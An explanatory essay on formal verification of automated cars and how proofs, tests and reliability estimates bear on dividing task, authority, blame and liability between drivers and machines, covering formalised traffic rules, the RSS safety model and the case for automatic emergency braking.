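# Verified Models and the Allocation of Responsibility and Authority between People and Machines

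## What a verified model is and what is being allocated

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive computer search to show that a model of a system meets a precisely stated requirement. All the major microprocessor makers use it on their designs, according to *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (2020). Since at least the early 2010s, researchers have also applied it to cars that share the driving with a person. Some of these studies also model the person, as a set of statements about how a driver will behave.

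Engineers, philosophers and lawyers disagree about two inferences that a proof of this kind seems to support. If an engineer has shown that a car will not cause a collision, the first inference is that the car should be allowed to overrule its driver. The second is that if a collision happens anyway, the driver did something wrong. They disagree partly because people use "verified" and "responsible" loosely, so it helps to know what a proof establishes and which sort of responsibility is at stake.

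Regulators have a practical interest in what a verified model is. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles. Manufacturers will have to supply evidence that their system "poses no unreasonable risk", according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A manufacturer might offer a proof about a model or a long record of driving without accidents, but the two support different conclusions.

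### A motorway example

Consider a car that can drive itself on a motorway but cannot cope with roadworks. When its sensors detect roadworks ahead, it signals the driver to take over. To reason about this arrangement, an engineer can build a *model* that leaves out almost everything about the car and the driver. The model has three states (machine drives, takeover requested, human drives) and a clock that starts at zero when the request goes out and counts whole seconds. The car reaches the roadworks when the clock shows twelve. From "machine drives", the model can stay where it is or move to "takeover requested". From there, either the driver takes the wheel or another second passes. Once the human is driving, they can switch the system back on.

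The *specification*, the statement of what the system must or must not do, is "no collision". A computer can do nothing with that phrase until somebody translates it into the vocabulary of the model, which contains no walls and no bodywork. Here the engineer decides that a collision means still being in "takeover requested" when the clock shows twelve. In temporal logic, a notation for claims about what holds at every moment or at some later one, the specification reads

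G ¬(requested ∧ clock = 12)

where G stands for "always", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and". This translation treats the car as safe for as long as the machine is driving normally, and as safe again once the human has the wheel. There may be good reasons for both simplifications, but the proof will not examine either of them.

The *assumption* is that the driver responds within ten seconds. In the model, this is a rule that if the clock shows ten and the request is still open, no further second can pass until the driver takes over. This rule is a very small *operator model*, the part of a formal model that describes the human.

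A model checker is a program that searches a model for violations of its specification. It starts from "machine drives", lists every configuration that could come next, and repeats this for each new configuration until it finds no more. With the assumption in place, the list has thirteen entries: machine drives, human drives, and takeover requested with the clock at each whole number from zero to ten. No entry has the clock at twelve, so the specification holds. The finite search covers an unlimited number of runs, because every run passes only through these thirteen configurations, however long it lasts and however often the driver switches the system on and off.

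If we delete the assumption and run the search again, the clock can go past ten, and the search finds two more configurations, at eleven and at twelve. The one at twelve breaks the specification, and the checker returns the path that led there, called a *counterexample*: the machine drives, the request goes out, twelve seconds pass without a response, and the car is at the roadworks. A designer can read the path step by step and decide what to change, such as making the car stop itself when nobody takes the wheel.

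The car was the same in both searches. The first search established that if the driver always responds within ten seconds, then the model never reaches a collision. A verified model is a model for which somebody has established a conditional of this form. How well the model matches any actual road is a separate matter. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) makes the usual distinction between verification and validation, and repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's informal version, in which verification answers "Am I building the product right?" and validation answers "Am I building the right product?" Whether ten seconds is a sensible figure for a real driver is a question of validation.

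The example simplifies real requirements in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer, accelerate and brake for extended periods on roads with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation's term for the takeover request is "transition demand". The system must escalate the demand after four seconds at the latest. If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin a manoeuvre that brings it to a standstill, but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began, unless there is a severe failure. The ten seconds is therefore a minimum time allowed for the driver to respond, not a measurement of how fast drivers react. The regulation's collision requirement is also looser than the example's "no collision", because it prohibits the system only from causing collisions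 that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Before a model checker could use that requirement, somebody would have to define "reasonably" in metres and seconds.

### Proofs, tests and estimates

Thirteen configurations are very few. If the engineer adds thirty components to the model, each either working or broken, the components alone have 2³⁰ combinations, a little over a billion, and the whole model has about fourteen billion configurations. This growth is called state explosion, and *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking*, a report on checking a vehicle control system, cites it as the main obstacle to model checking.

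The engineers on that project turned to bounded model checking, which searches only paths that stay under a fixed number of steps. Such a search can miss errors that lie deeper. In the motorway example without the assumption about the driver, the collision lies thirteen steps from the start, so a search that stops after twelve does not find it. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) covers the safety aspects of the same project (a fail-operational system is one that keeps working after a component has failed). The engineers bounded the search depth, divided the checking into segments, and considered only combinations of failures within the scope of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. These measures are sensible, and large problems could not be checked without them. But "every state" in a project like this means every state within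 limits that someone chose, so anyone basing a decision on the result should ask what those limits were.

In theorem proving, the engineer writes down general statements about the system, instead of listing its states, and derives the specification from them by rules of logic, usually with software that checks each step and finds many of the steps itself. For the takeover, let L be the time from the request to the roadworks and R the longest time a driver takes to respond, and suppose that R is less than L. The driver has the wheel by time R, and the car arrives later, at time L, so the human is driving on arrival. The argument holds for every such pair of numbers, including fractions of a second, which no finite list of configurations could cover.

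Writing the argument out also reveals a gap. The conclusion follows only if the driver keeps the wheel, and nothing so far rules out handing control back to the machine one second before the roadworks. This possibility was not visible in the three-state model because its clock restarts at every new request, giving the car another twelve seconds. Both methods can correctly answer a question that differs slightly from the one that matters.

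Luckcuck's example of theorem proving on a real design is a proof by Mitsch and colleagues that a ground rover keeps a sufficient distance from stationary and moving obstacles. They reported that their software carried out 85 per cent of the proof steps automatically. Luckcuck adds that theorem proving takes longer to learn than model checking and that its results are harder to explain to people without a mathematical background. That could be a problem if the results are one day used as evidence in court.

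Unlike both methods, testing runs the system itself, or a simulation of it, in chosen situations. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of a formal safety model for self-driving cars, explains that verification ensures that all the situations that can arise in a model of the physics are safe, while testing examines some representative ones and gives evidence that the model works as expected. Verification and testing each catch problems that the other misses. A thousand test drives may never include one in which the driver takes eleven seconds longer than usual, but a test drive can reveal worn brakes, which no amount of work on the three-state model would reveal.

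A statistical reliability estimate is a failure rate inferred from the results of tests or ordinary use. Suppose 3,000 drivers, drawn at random from the people who will use the system, all respond to the request in time. A statistician can state with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one driver in a thousand would fail to. The estimate allows for some failures, and it holds for the population and conditions that produced the sample. *Data-Driven Probabilistic Evaluation of Logic Properties with PAC-Confidence on Mealy Machines* (2025) applies the idea to a lane-keeping system about as small as the motorway example. The car is in its lane, on the left boundary, on the right boundary, or out of the lane with an alarm sounding. The method estimates the probability of safe behaviour from observed data, and the amount of data determines the confidence.

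Some model checkers can also prove results about models in which each step has a probability, so the engineer could replace the flat assumption about the driver with a probability of 0.998 that the driver takes over before the roadworks. The chance of a collision is then 0.002 for each request. Over a thousand independent requests, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. The arithmetic is certain, but the 0.998 is an estimate, and all the uncertainty about real drivers is now in that estimate.

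Researchers have tried to represent the human with more than a single number. *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2013) writes psychological models of drivers as computer programs and checks driver and vehicle together. *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska, 2019) takes a driver model built in ACT-R, a general computational theory of how people perceive, remember and act, reduces it to a finite set of states with probabilities attached, and verifies its behaviour in multi-lane motorway traffic. A richer operator model makes the verified result more informative, but the result is still conditional on drivers behaving as the model describes.

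### What there is to allocate

When the car signals and the driver takes the wheel, the "responsibility" that passes to the driver could mean at least six different things, and some of them can pass without the others.

The plainest thing being allocated is the *task*, which in driving means who steers, who brakes and who watches the road. Regulators tend to attach other things to the task, such as responsibility. The United Nations regulation on driver assistance, No. 171, states that such systems do not completely take over the driving task, "thus the responsibility remains with the driver". The word "thus" implies that responsibility follows the task, which is a substantial claim, and the passage doesn't specify which kind of responsibility is meant.

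*Authority* is the power to decide or act, including the power to override the other party. Someone can have the task without the final say, as a learner driver does when the instructor has a second brake pedal. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping divides authority between the driver and the car. Its introduction describes the driver as able to override the system at any time, but a later paragraph lets the car reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input when it detects that the input is about to cause a collision.

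*Causal responsibility* is the part an agent's action played in bringing about an outcome. A driver who has a first, unforeseeable seizure and hits a parked car has caused the damage, but few people would blame him. Blame belongs to *moral responsibility*, which most philosophers take to require that the agent knew, or should have known, what was going on and had some control over it. Machines plainly can be causally responsible. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes the question of whether a machine could ever be a moral agent as "still far from settled", and suggests that moral agency may be a matter of degree. In the paper's account, a machine has no personal motive to behave well. The motive comes from its designers, users and regulators, who need assurance about what it will do. Saying that "the machine was at fault" may therefore mean only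 that it malfunctioned, or it may be a way of blaming somebody who built or approved it.

*Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision to others and accept the consequences. *Legal liability* is the duty under law to pay compensation or bear punishment, and it can exist without moral blame.

These can fall to different parties even when no automation is involved. A courier firm hires a driver with a clean record, trains her well, sets reasonable schedules and forbids using a phone at the wheel. One afternoon she reads a message while driving and hits a cyclist. She had the task of driving and authority over the van at that moment, while the firm had authority over her route and her job. She caused the injury and deserves the blame. Yet in England, the United States and many other countries the cyclist can recover compensation from the firm, because the law makes employers liable for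 their staff's negligence in the course of their work, however careful the employer has been. And if investigators want to know how the firm enforces its phone ban, the transport manager will have to explain it, although he was not at the scene.

The law has reasons for making the firm pay even when it has done nothing wrong, among them that the firm profits from the deliveries and can insure against the accidents. A mismatch between other items on the list is harder to defend. Designers of shared control generally hold that people's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and that their authority should not exceed their ability. An operator blamed for the actions of a machine he had no power to stop has a fair complaint.

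Before a system goes into use, may a verification result decide whether the person or the machine should have authority? After an accident, may it decide who was at fault? The same result may be more useful for one question than for the other. A very low estimated failure rate is directly relevant to whether the machine should be allowed to take control, but it is little help to an investigator trying to establish what happened in a particular accident. A proof that the machine always keeps its distance seems more relevant to that accident, provided that the proof's assumptions held at the time.

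The debate has four main positions. Some argue that a machine is cleared of blame if it is proved to have kept to the agreed rules, and that the fault lies with whoever broke them. Others argue that demonstrated reliability at a task justifies giving the machine authority over people in that task. A third position is that no proof, however good, can relieve people of a responsibility that belongs to them. A fourth is that a proof counts only as evidence within an assurance case, a written argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, and only if a named person or organisation answers for that argument.

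## The view that a proof of rule-following clears the machine of blame

When two drivers collide, insurers and courts usually begin by asking which of them broke a rule. Some engineers want to judge automated cars the same way, but with a mathematical proof that the car followed the rules in place of witness statements. In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Rizaldi and Althoff note that when two autonomous vehicles collide, it is unclear which one is responsible. They propose that engineers treat the traffic rules as requirements on the vehicle. They argue that if engineers can prove the vehicle always satisfies those requirements while it operates, it cannot be held responsible for a collision.

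People already accept that a driver who followed every rule and was hit anyway is not usually to blame, and the argument applies the same standard to machines. A machine could meet that standard with better evidence than most human drivers have, because a recorder can store its speed and position throughout the journey and a program can compare the record with the rules. If a proof covers every future journey, the manufacturer knows before selling the car that the car will never break a rule. All of this requires someone to write the rules in a form that a program can check.

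### From the Vienna Convention to logic

Rizaldi and Althoff started from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that many countries have ratified. They considered only controlled-access highways, because these have no pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming traffic, and because they expected fully autonomous cars to become legal there first. They took five rules, on avoiding damage, keeping to the rightmost lane, speed, distance and braking, plus an exemption for priority vehicles. They wrote these in Isabelle/HOL, a program for proving theorems.

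Each rule became a statement about a *trace*, an idealised version of the record that a car's black box might keep. Position, orientation, speed and acceleration change continuously in a trace, while the occupied lane and the brake light change only at particular moments. The brake-light rule, for instance, is that the light is on at every moment in the trace when the acceleration is negative. Even one second contains infinitely many moments, so no program can test them one at a time. The checking procedure instead goes through the trace's events, which are finite in number. The two researchers report a proof that the procedure gives the right answer for the brake-light rule, and they describe a pattern for deriving the others.

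The translation into logic left out much of the treaty. The Convention requires drivers to adapt their speed to visibility, road friction and other traffic as well as to the signs, but the logical version only compares the speed with the signed limit. The Convention allows braking only for safety reasons, which Rizaldi and Althoff found too abstract to formalise, so their version covers only the lights. For the distance rule, they assumed that both cars brake at the same instant and equally hard. Two cars at the same speed then stop exactly as far apart as they began, so a car one metre behind a lorry at 100 km/h passes the check. They flagged both assumptions as simplifications, but a proof of compliance with this rule would be very little evidence of whether the car was following too closely.

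The rule against causing damage, as written in the logic, requires that the car's outline never overlap with a road boundary or another vehicle. Any collision is an overlap, so a stationary car that another car rams from behind breaks the rule, and so does the car that rams it. An investigator would have to use the other four rules to distinguish between the two cases. A proof that a car always satisfies all five rules would have to show that it never collides with anything, and nobody can prove that for a car that shares the road with other people.

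Translation can also go wrong in smaller ways. In prose, Rizaldi and Althoff exempt a car from keeping to the rightmost lane if it is a priority vehicle or is overtaking. The printed formula has an "or" where it needs an "and", so it exempts only priority vehicles that are overtaking. Read literally, it forbids ordinary cars to overtake. This may be only a misprint, but a proof assistant would accept either formula, because it checks the reasoning and has no access to the treaty. Catching such errors takes readers who know the law, and Rizaldi and Althoff left consultation with legal and transport experts to future work.

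### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Two years later, researchers at Mobileye, an Intel-owned maker of driver-assistance technology, set out to guarantee that a self-driving car would never *cause* a collision, instead of promising that it would never be in one. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) pointed out that a car surrounded by traffic cannot ensure that no other car will hit it, and that the only way to avoid being surrounded is to stay in the car park. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the principle in the law of civil wrongs that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

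The model formalises five common-sense rules. A driver should not hit the car in front, should not cut in recklessly, should not insist on the right of way, should take care where visibility is poor, and should avoid any accident that he can avoid without causing another. To turn the first of these into a formula, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered the worst case that a following car should be ready for. The leader brakes as hard as the model allows. The follower has not noticed yet and speeds up for a moment, and when it does react, it brakes only as hard as the model requires. The smallest safe gap is

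d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_follow) − v_f² / (2·b_lead)

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number. The symbols, slightly simplified from the original, mean the following:

- v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the response time, the delay before the rear car starts to brake.
- a is the greatest acceleration of the rear car during that delay.
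- b_follow is the least braking that the rear car must deliver afterwards.
- b_lead is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car.

The first two terms add up to the distance the follower covers before it reacts. The third is the follower's stopping distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the leader's stopping distance.

When the gap falls below d, the situation counts as dangerous, and both cars must make a *proper response*. For ρ seconds the follower may do anything except accelerate by more than a. After that it must brake by at least b_follow until the gap is safe again. The leader must not brake harder than b_lead. A similar formula covers sideways distance, so a driver who swings into a gap that is too short must stop moving sideways. If one car fails to respond properly, the other must swerve or brake harder if it can escape that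 way without endangering anyone else.

The rule for assigning blame is that a car is responsible for an accident if it did not make the proper response. Under this rule, each car is either responsible or not, whereas *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) offers a measure of how much each party contributed.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that no cars will collide if they all follow the rules. Two cars that start at a safe distance cannot collide unless the gap between them first becomes dangerous. If it does, both cars make the proper response, and the formula leaves them enough room to do so even in the worst case. Either the gap becomes safe again, or the follower stops and waits until it is. The same argument then applies again from that safe distance, for as long as the cars are driving.

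The same reasoning extends to a road full of cars because the required responses never conflict. In a single lane, each neighbour sets an upper limit on a car's acceleration, and the car obeys the strictest limit. If the model also required a driver to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, a car behind a braking vehicle could be required to slow down and speed up at the same time, and this proof would fail.

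It follows that if there is a collision, somebody did not comply, so a theorem about safety becomes a method for finding who is at fault. But the car that broke the rules need not be one that collided. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the car in front swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle. The follower has no room to swerve and hits the stationary vehicle. It is not responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the car ahead was keeping its own safe distance. The car that swerved broke the rules but did not hit anything. The three researchers concede that in such a case there may be "no clear responsibility".

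### A crash at 82 metres

Let both cars travel at 30 m/s, or 108 km/h. The follower takes 0.5 s to respond, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at no less than 4 m/s². Before it reacts it covers 15.25 m and reaches 31 m/s, and it needs another 120.1 m to stop, for a total of about 135.4 m. If the leader can brake at 8 m/s², it stops in 56.25 m, and the safe gap is the difference, about 79 m. If the leader can brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 45 m, and the safe gap is about 90 m.

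Now suppose that the follower is 82 m behind when the leader brakes at 10 m/s². The follower reacts exactly as the formula assumes, but it can brake at no more than 4 m/s² and has no free lane to swerve into. The leader's rear bumper stops 127 m ahead of where the follower's front bumper was when the leader began braking. The follower needs 135.4 m to stop, so it hits the leader at about 8 m/s, or 29 km/h.

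Blame for the same crash depends on the value the regulator set for b_lead. If it was 8, the follower is blameless because it kept more than the required gap and responded properly, and the leader is responsible because it exceeded the model's braking limit. If it was 10, the leader did nothing wrong, and the follower was at fault for keeping a gap of only 82 m before either car braked.

### What the proponents expect to gain

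Either setting at least gives a definite answer that both parties could have looked up beforehand. Mobileye emphasized this when it launched the model. According to Electronic Design's *Formula Accounts for Fault in Self-Driving Vehicle Accidents*, the company wanted clear rules for fault in advance, so that recorded data could settle responsibility "quickly and conclusively". Two courts with the same data and parameters would reach the same verdict, which isn't guaranteed when each court decides for itself what a reasonable driver would have done.

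Proponents also expect the rules to change what manufacturers build. The usual alternative is to let the cars drive until their safety record is convincing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that to show a car causes no more than one death in a billion hours of driving, a company would need about a billion hours of data, or thirty billion miles, and would have to start again after every change to the planning software. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, warned that without an agreed model, companies would boast about who had more sensors or test miles and would sell over-engineered cars that few people could afford. With a public formula, a manufacturer knows what it has to achieve, and it has a financial reason to comply if doing so keeps it out of court.

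This incentive seems real to me only up to the minimum gap the formula sets. A manufacturer that wants to avoid blame gains nothing by leaving 100 m where the rule requires 79 m.

The fifth rule softens this a little, because it requires a car to avoid accidents that others would cause. Shashua also insists that good judgement means avoiding accidents and not merely blame.

### Who chooses the numbers

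The crash at 82 m shows how much depends on a parameter, and the follower's braking has even more influence than the leader's. If the follower could guarantee braking at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the safe gap behind a leader that brakes at up to 8 would shrink from 79 m to 19 m. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) calculated safe gaps for two cars at 25 m/s that ranged from 1.4 m, for a follower with excellent brakes behind a leader with poor ones, to 727 m, for a follower on ice behind a leader on a good surface.

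Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that every driver has to assume something about the car in front, since nobody can see how good its brakes are. A driver who assumed unlimited braking would have to treat every car ahead as stationary. They want regulators to set the assumed values, and Mobileye adds that regulators can adjust them to the country and the situation. Koopman and colleagues, whose work Intel funded, suggest dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as dry flat motorway or icy hill, each with its own limits and its own proof. They admit that this only shifts the uncertainty to whether the car has correctly recognised which region it is in.

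The reply is reasonable. Speed limits are also numbers that an authority picks, and few people think this makes speeding tickets illegitimate. But the follower at 82 m is innocent because a regulator, weighing safety against the flow of traffic, chose 8 over 10. The proof shows only that the verdict follows from that choice.

### Errors in the formula and in the sensors

The original safety argument was a proof on paper. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) restated part of the model precisely enough for a theorem prover and found several inconsistencies, including a borderline case in which the moment used to assign blame had no defined value. They also looked at nine automatic verification tools and concluded that none could express the properties they wanted to check.

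Koopman and colleagues found a more practical gap. The distance formula compares only where the two cars stop, which is enough if the follower brakes less strongly than the leader, as the original proof assumes. If the follower brakes more strongly, the cars can collide while both are still moving, even if the formula has the follower stopping behind the leader. Suppose a follower at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² after a response time of 0.5 s, during which it does not accelerate, and a leader at 20 m/s brakes at 4 m/s². The formula gives a minimum gap of 21.25 m, but the cars need 23.5 m to avoid a collision. A follower 22 m behind would therefore satisfy the formula and still hit the car in front. Koopman and colleagues published an extended formula that covers such cases.

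Sensor errors cause a different problem, because the proof covers the car's decisions and assumes that the car knows where everything is. Suppose the radar measures a gap of 95 m when the true gap is 70 m. The planning software responds correctly to a 95 m gap, and the car crashes. The blame rule as written uses the true distance, so the car is responsible, whatever its manufacturer has proved about the planning software.

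Mobileye uses redundancy to reduce sensor errors. Electronic Design describes three separately engineered systems, one using cameras, one a high-definition map, and one radar and laser sensing, which the company says it can validate with 100,000 hours of driving. If two systems each miss one object in 10,000 and their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same object once in 100 million. But if heavy snow blinds both at once, their failures are related and the probabilities can't simply be multiplied. Redundancy can make sensor errors very rare, but because their rate is a statistical estimate, Mobileye can claim only that the car will seldom be at fault, not that it never will be.

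### Rules that conflict

A car cannot obey every rule when two of them conflict. *Correctness and Completeness of Programming Instructions for Traffic Circulation* (Glavaničová and Pascucci, 2021) gives an example from Italy. A pedestrian steps into the road away from any crossing, and the driver can avoid hitting him only by moving into the emergency lane. The Italian Highway Code requires drivers to be able to stop for foreseeable obstacles, from which Glavaničová and Pascucci infer a duty not to hit the pedestrian. The Code also reserves the emergency lane for emergency stops. Any sensible driver knows which rule matters more, but someone has to program that priority into an automated car.

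They distinguish two ways an encoding of the rules can fail. It is *incorrect* if following its instructions would lead the car to break a rule in some situation, and *incomplete* if its instructions do not enable the car to comply in some situation. On a road with a limit of 120 km/h, an instruction never to exceed 80 is correct, and so is one never to exceed 100. Completeness is much harder, and they doubt that anyone can fully achieve it, because traffic produces too many kinds of situation. Even a correct and complete encoding needs an order of priority, and they would put the protection of life above traffic conventions.

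Rizaldi and Althoff had faced a small version of this problem. The Convention exempts priority vehicles from every rule on their list except the duty to avoid damage. They sensibly applied the exemption only to the lane rule, because an ambulance that ignored safe distances could cause a crash, but in doing so they made a small piece of law themselves.

Shashua replies that RSS lets a car cross a solid line or break other traffic laws to escape a collision, provided that it does not cause another one. The car may not choose a lesser accident over a worse one, since the software might overlook something like a baby in the back seat. He adds that society could permit such trades and assign the whole chain of damage to whoever started it. This deals with the Italian case but gives up the original claim that obeying the traffic rules clears a car of blame, since a car may now break them and still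 be blameless. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), a study partly about RSS, restates some of its rules in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to expose ambiguities and to check by computer whether the rules are consistent.

### Compliance and reasonable care

In English and American negligence law, a driver who has broken no traffic regulation can still have driven carelessly. A standard example is keeping to the speed limit past a school in thick fog. What the law requires beyond the written rules is often hard to translate into logic, and Rizaldi and Althoff had to leave out visibility, among other things.

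RSS aims at reasonable care itself, so the objection to it must take a different form. Suppose a car approaches a crossing on a green light while a pedestrian waits on the pavement. Under the model, the car may continue at normal speed, and if the pedestrian steps out when it is too late to stop, the car is not responsible. That seems right for an adult who is looking at the traffic. If the pedestrian is a small child chasing a ball, a court could well ask why the car did not slow down. Koopman and colleagues use a similar case and would have the car slow to a very low speed when a ball rolls into the street. Their version reduces the risk, but somebody still has to list the warning signs that a careful driver would notice.

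Shashua says it is a misunderstanding to think the model would make manufacturers immune from liability. He challenged critics to find an accident in which its verdict conflicts with common sense, and said that Mobileye had found none among 37 crash scenarios from the American road safety regulator, which cover 99.4 per cent of some six million crashes. This is some evidence for his view, but Mobileye was assessing its own model, and fitting a category of crash into the model is easier than agreeing with a court about a particular crash. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* concedes that following the letter of the law does not ensure low risk.

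Courts may also not need a formula for reasonable care. *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2020) disputes the common view that the existing law of negligence and defective design cannot handle crashes involving robots. If Casey is right, courts can keep deciding what reasonable care requires, and a formula is one party's proposal. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues come close to saying this when they describe the norms of care as fluid and gradually clarified through precedent. Until a legislature gives their formula legal force, a proof of compliance is evidence of care that a court may find insufficient.

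### From a formula to a standard

The attempt to standardise these ideas has produced something more modest than a rule for assigning blame. The work took place in a group at the IEEE, a professional body for engineers that publishes technical standards. Jack Weast of Intel, one of Koopman's co-authors, chaired the group until 2022. In the first half of 2020, according to IEEE (2020), the group still planned to define an example model that would conform to its standard. The standard it published in April 2022, IEEE 2846, instead lists the minimum assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users that developers must consider when they build a safety model. Worked examples appear only in non-binding annexes. According to IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the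 overall system.

Weast stepped down when he took a new post at Intel, and Francesca Favaro of the robotaxi company Waymo became acting chair (IEEE, 2022). A companion document, IEEE 3321, followed in April 2025. It explains how to decide which assumptions apply in a given scene and how to find suitable values for them, so whoever applies the standard still chooses between 8 and 10 m/s². In May 2026 the group released an amendment to IEEE 2846 that covers more scenarios and road users. IEEE (2026) lists eight voting companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber but not Mobileye, and announces a July 2026 workshop to consider new projects.

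Some researchers have also taken only part of the original model. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) uses the model's pairing of a safe condition with a required response to prove that vehicles are safe, and explicitly leaves out the principles of responsibility. The IEEE's scope statements likewise set out what developers should assume about other drivers, but contain no rule for deciding who was at fault.

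## The view that demonstrated reliability justifies giving the machine authority

Rules for assigning blame apply only after a crash, but a car's designer must decide long beforehand whether the car may brake when the driver has not asked it to, or refuse to steer where the driver is steering. Engineers in the tradition of human-centred automation, which wants people and machines to work together with a person in charge, usually decide against both because they hold that the human must have final authority over the machine. Traffic law has tended towards the same position. Article 13.1 of the Vienna Convention requires drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances".

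The principle has sensible reasons behind it. The driver is responsible for the car's safety, so the driver should have the power to keep it safe. People also tend to know things that machines do not. In *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding*, Inagaki (2008) quotes the aviation researcher Charles Billings as writing that the user almost always knows more than the machine about the state of the world. Inagaki answers that this depends on the user. Airline pilots train throughout their careers, while most drivers receive no training after they pass their test.

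Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, attack the principle directly. They argue that in some situations a person will probably act too late or do the wrong thing, and a machine that can act only on orders is no help. The machine should then take authority for a short time without waiting for an order. They do not claim that machines generally have better judgement than people. They support their argument with two cases from driving.

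### Braking for a driver who has not reacted

In the braking case, the car ahead slows sharply and the driver behind has not responded. The computer first classifies the traffic situation as safe or unsafe. If it is unsafe, the computer checks whether the driver is already braking. If the driver is not, the computer can either sound a warning or apply the emergency brakes.

Inagaki and Sheridan write U for a situation that really is unsafe and "U", in quotation marks, for the computer's judgement that it is. NA means that the driver is taking no action, and "NA" is the computer's judgement to that effect. IA means that the driver initiates the right action on hearing the warning. The vertical bar reads "given that". In a dangerous situation with an inactive driver, the probability that a warning prevents the accident is

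P("U"|U) · P("NA"|NA) · P(IA|warning)

and the probability that automatic braking prevents it is

P("U"|U) · P("NA"|NA)

Automatic braking does not depend on the driver's response. Since the probability that a driver responds to a warning in time is at most one, automatic braking can never do worse than a warning in this situation, and it does better whenever some drivers would ignore the warning or respond too slowly.

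This is a probability analysis, not a formal proof. The inequality is certain but nearly trivial, and everything of practical interest depends on numbers that engineers have to estimate from tests. The analysis also assumes that the brakes work whenever the computer triggers them and that the two checks fail independently.

In an invented example, the computer recognises 95 per cent of dangerous situations and 99 per cent of inactive drivers, and 70 per cent of drivers respond to a warning in time. The warning then prevents 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.7, or about 66 per cent, of the accidents, while automatic braking prevents about 94 per cent. In 100 dangerous episodes, automatic braking prevents 28 accidents that the warning would not.

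The computer also makes mistakes when the road is safe. Suppose it misclassifies 1 per cent of safe episodes as dangerous, and there are 1,000 safe episodes, with the driver not braking, for every dangerous one. The 100 dangerous episodes then come with 100,000 safe ones, and the car brakes hard needlessly in 0.01 × 0.99 of these, or 990 episodes. That is about 35 needless emergency brakings for each extra accident prevented.

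Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm needless braking does. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that another car may rear-end one that brakes needlessly. If one in 35 needless brakings led to a crash as serious as the ones prevented, automatic braking would have no advantage over the warning. A needless warning does less immediate harm, but drivers who hear 990 of them will probably start to ignore them, and the 70 per cent would fall.

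By the same figures, the car brakes for nothing 990 times for every 94 times it brakes for a real danger, so when the computer takes over there is only about one chance in twelve that it is right. A manufacturer could still truthfully say that the system recognises 95 per cent of dangerous situations. Anyone deciding whether to give a machine authority because of its reliability should therefore ask what its false alarm rate is and how often danger occurs.

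Designers can improve the odds by letting the computer collect more information before it acts. Inagaki and Sheridan note that waiting undermines a warning, because the driver still needs time to understand it and react. Automatic braking is less affected by the delay. If waiting cut the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, and the brakes could still stop the car in time, there would be three or four needless brakings, instead of 35, for each accident that an early warning would have failed to prevent. This is a better argument for machine authority than the inequality, because it explains why the machine's advantage is greatest in the last second or two before a collision.

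In Japan, emergency braking systems at first only softened collisions and did not try to avoid them. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, traces this to the authorities' concern that drivers would stop watching the road if the car took care of every emergency. He doubts that they would, because the system acts rarely and for only a few seconds, so a driver who relied on it would risk his life and gain nothing. That is a fair point about the emergency itself, but a driver who trusts the brakes might also look at a phone more often during the uneventful hours before it. Automatic emergency braking has since become compulsory on new cars in the European Union.

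### Stopping a driver who wants to change lanes

In the second case, the driver is about to pull out and has not noticed a faster car coming up in the next lane. The danger comes from what the driver is doing, so the computer has to begin with the driver's behaviour. Frequent glances at the side mirror, for example, suggest that a lane change is coming. The computer checks whether the lane is clear only after it detects such signs.

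If it is not, the car can sound a warning. It can also offer what Inagaki and Sheridan call soft protection, which makes the steering wheel stiffer but lets a determined driver push through. Under hard protection the car ignores the driver's steering for a while, and the driver cannot override it. Writing A for the driver's action and BO for breaking it off, the probabilities of preventing an accident are

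- P("A"|A) · P("U"|U) · P(BO|warning) for the warning,
- P("A"|A) · P("U"|U) · P(BO|soft protection) for soft protection, and
- P("A"|A) · P("U"|U) for hard protection.

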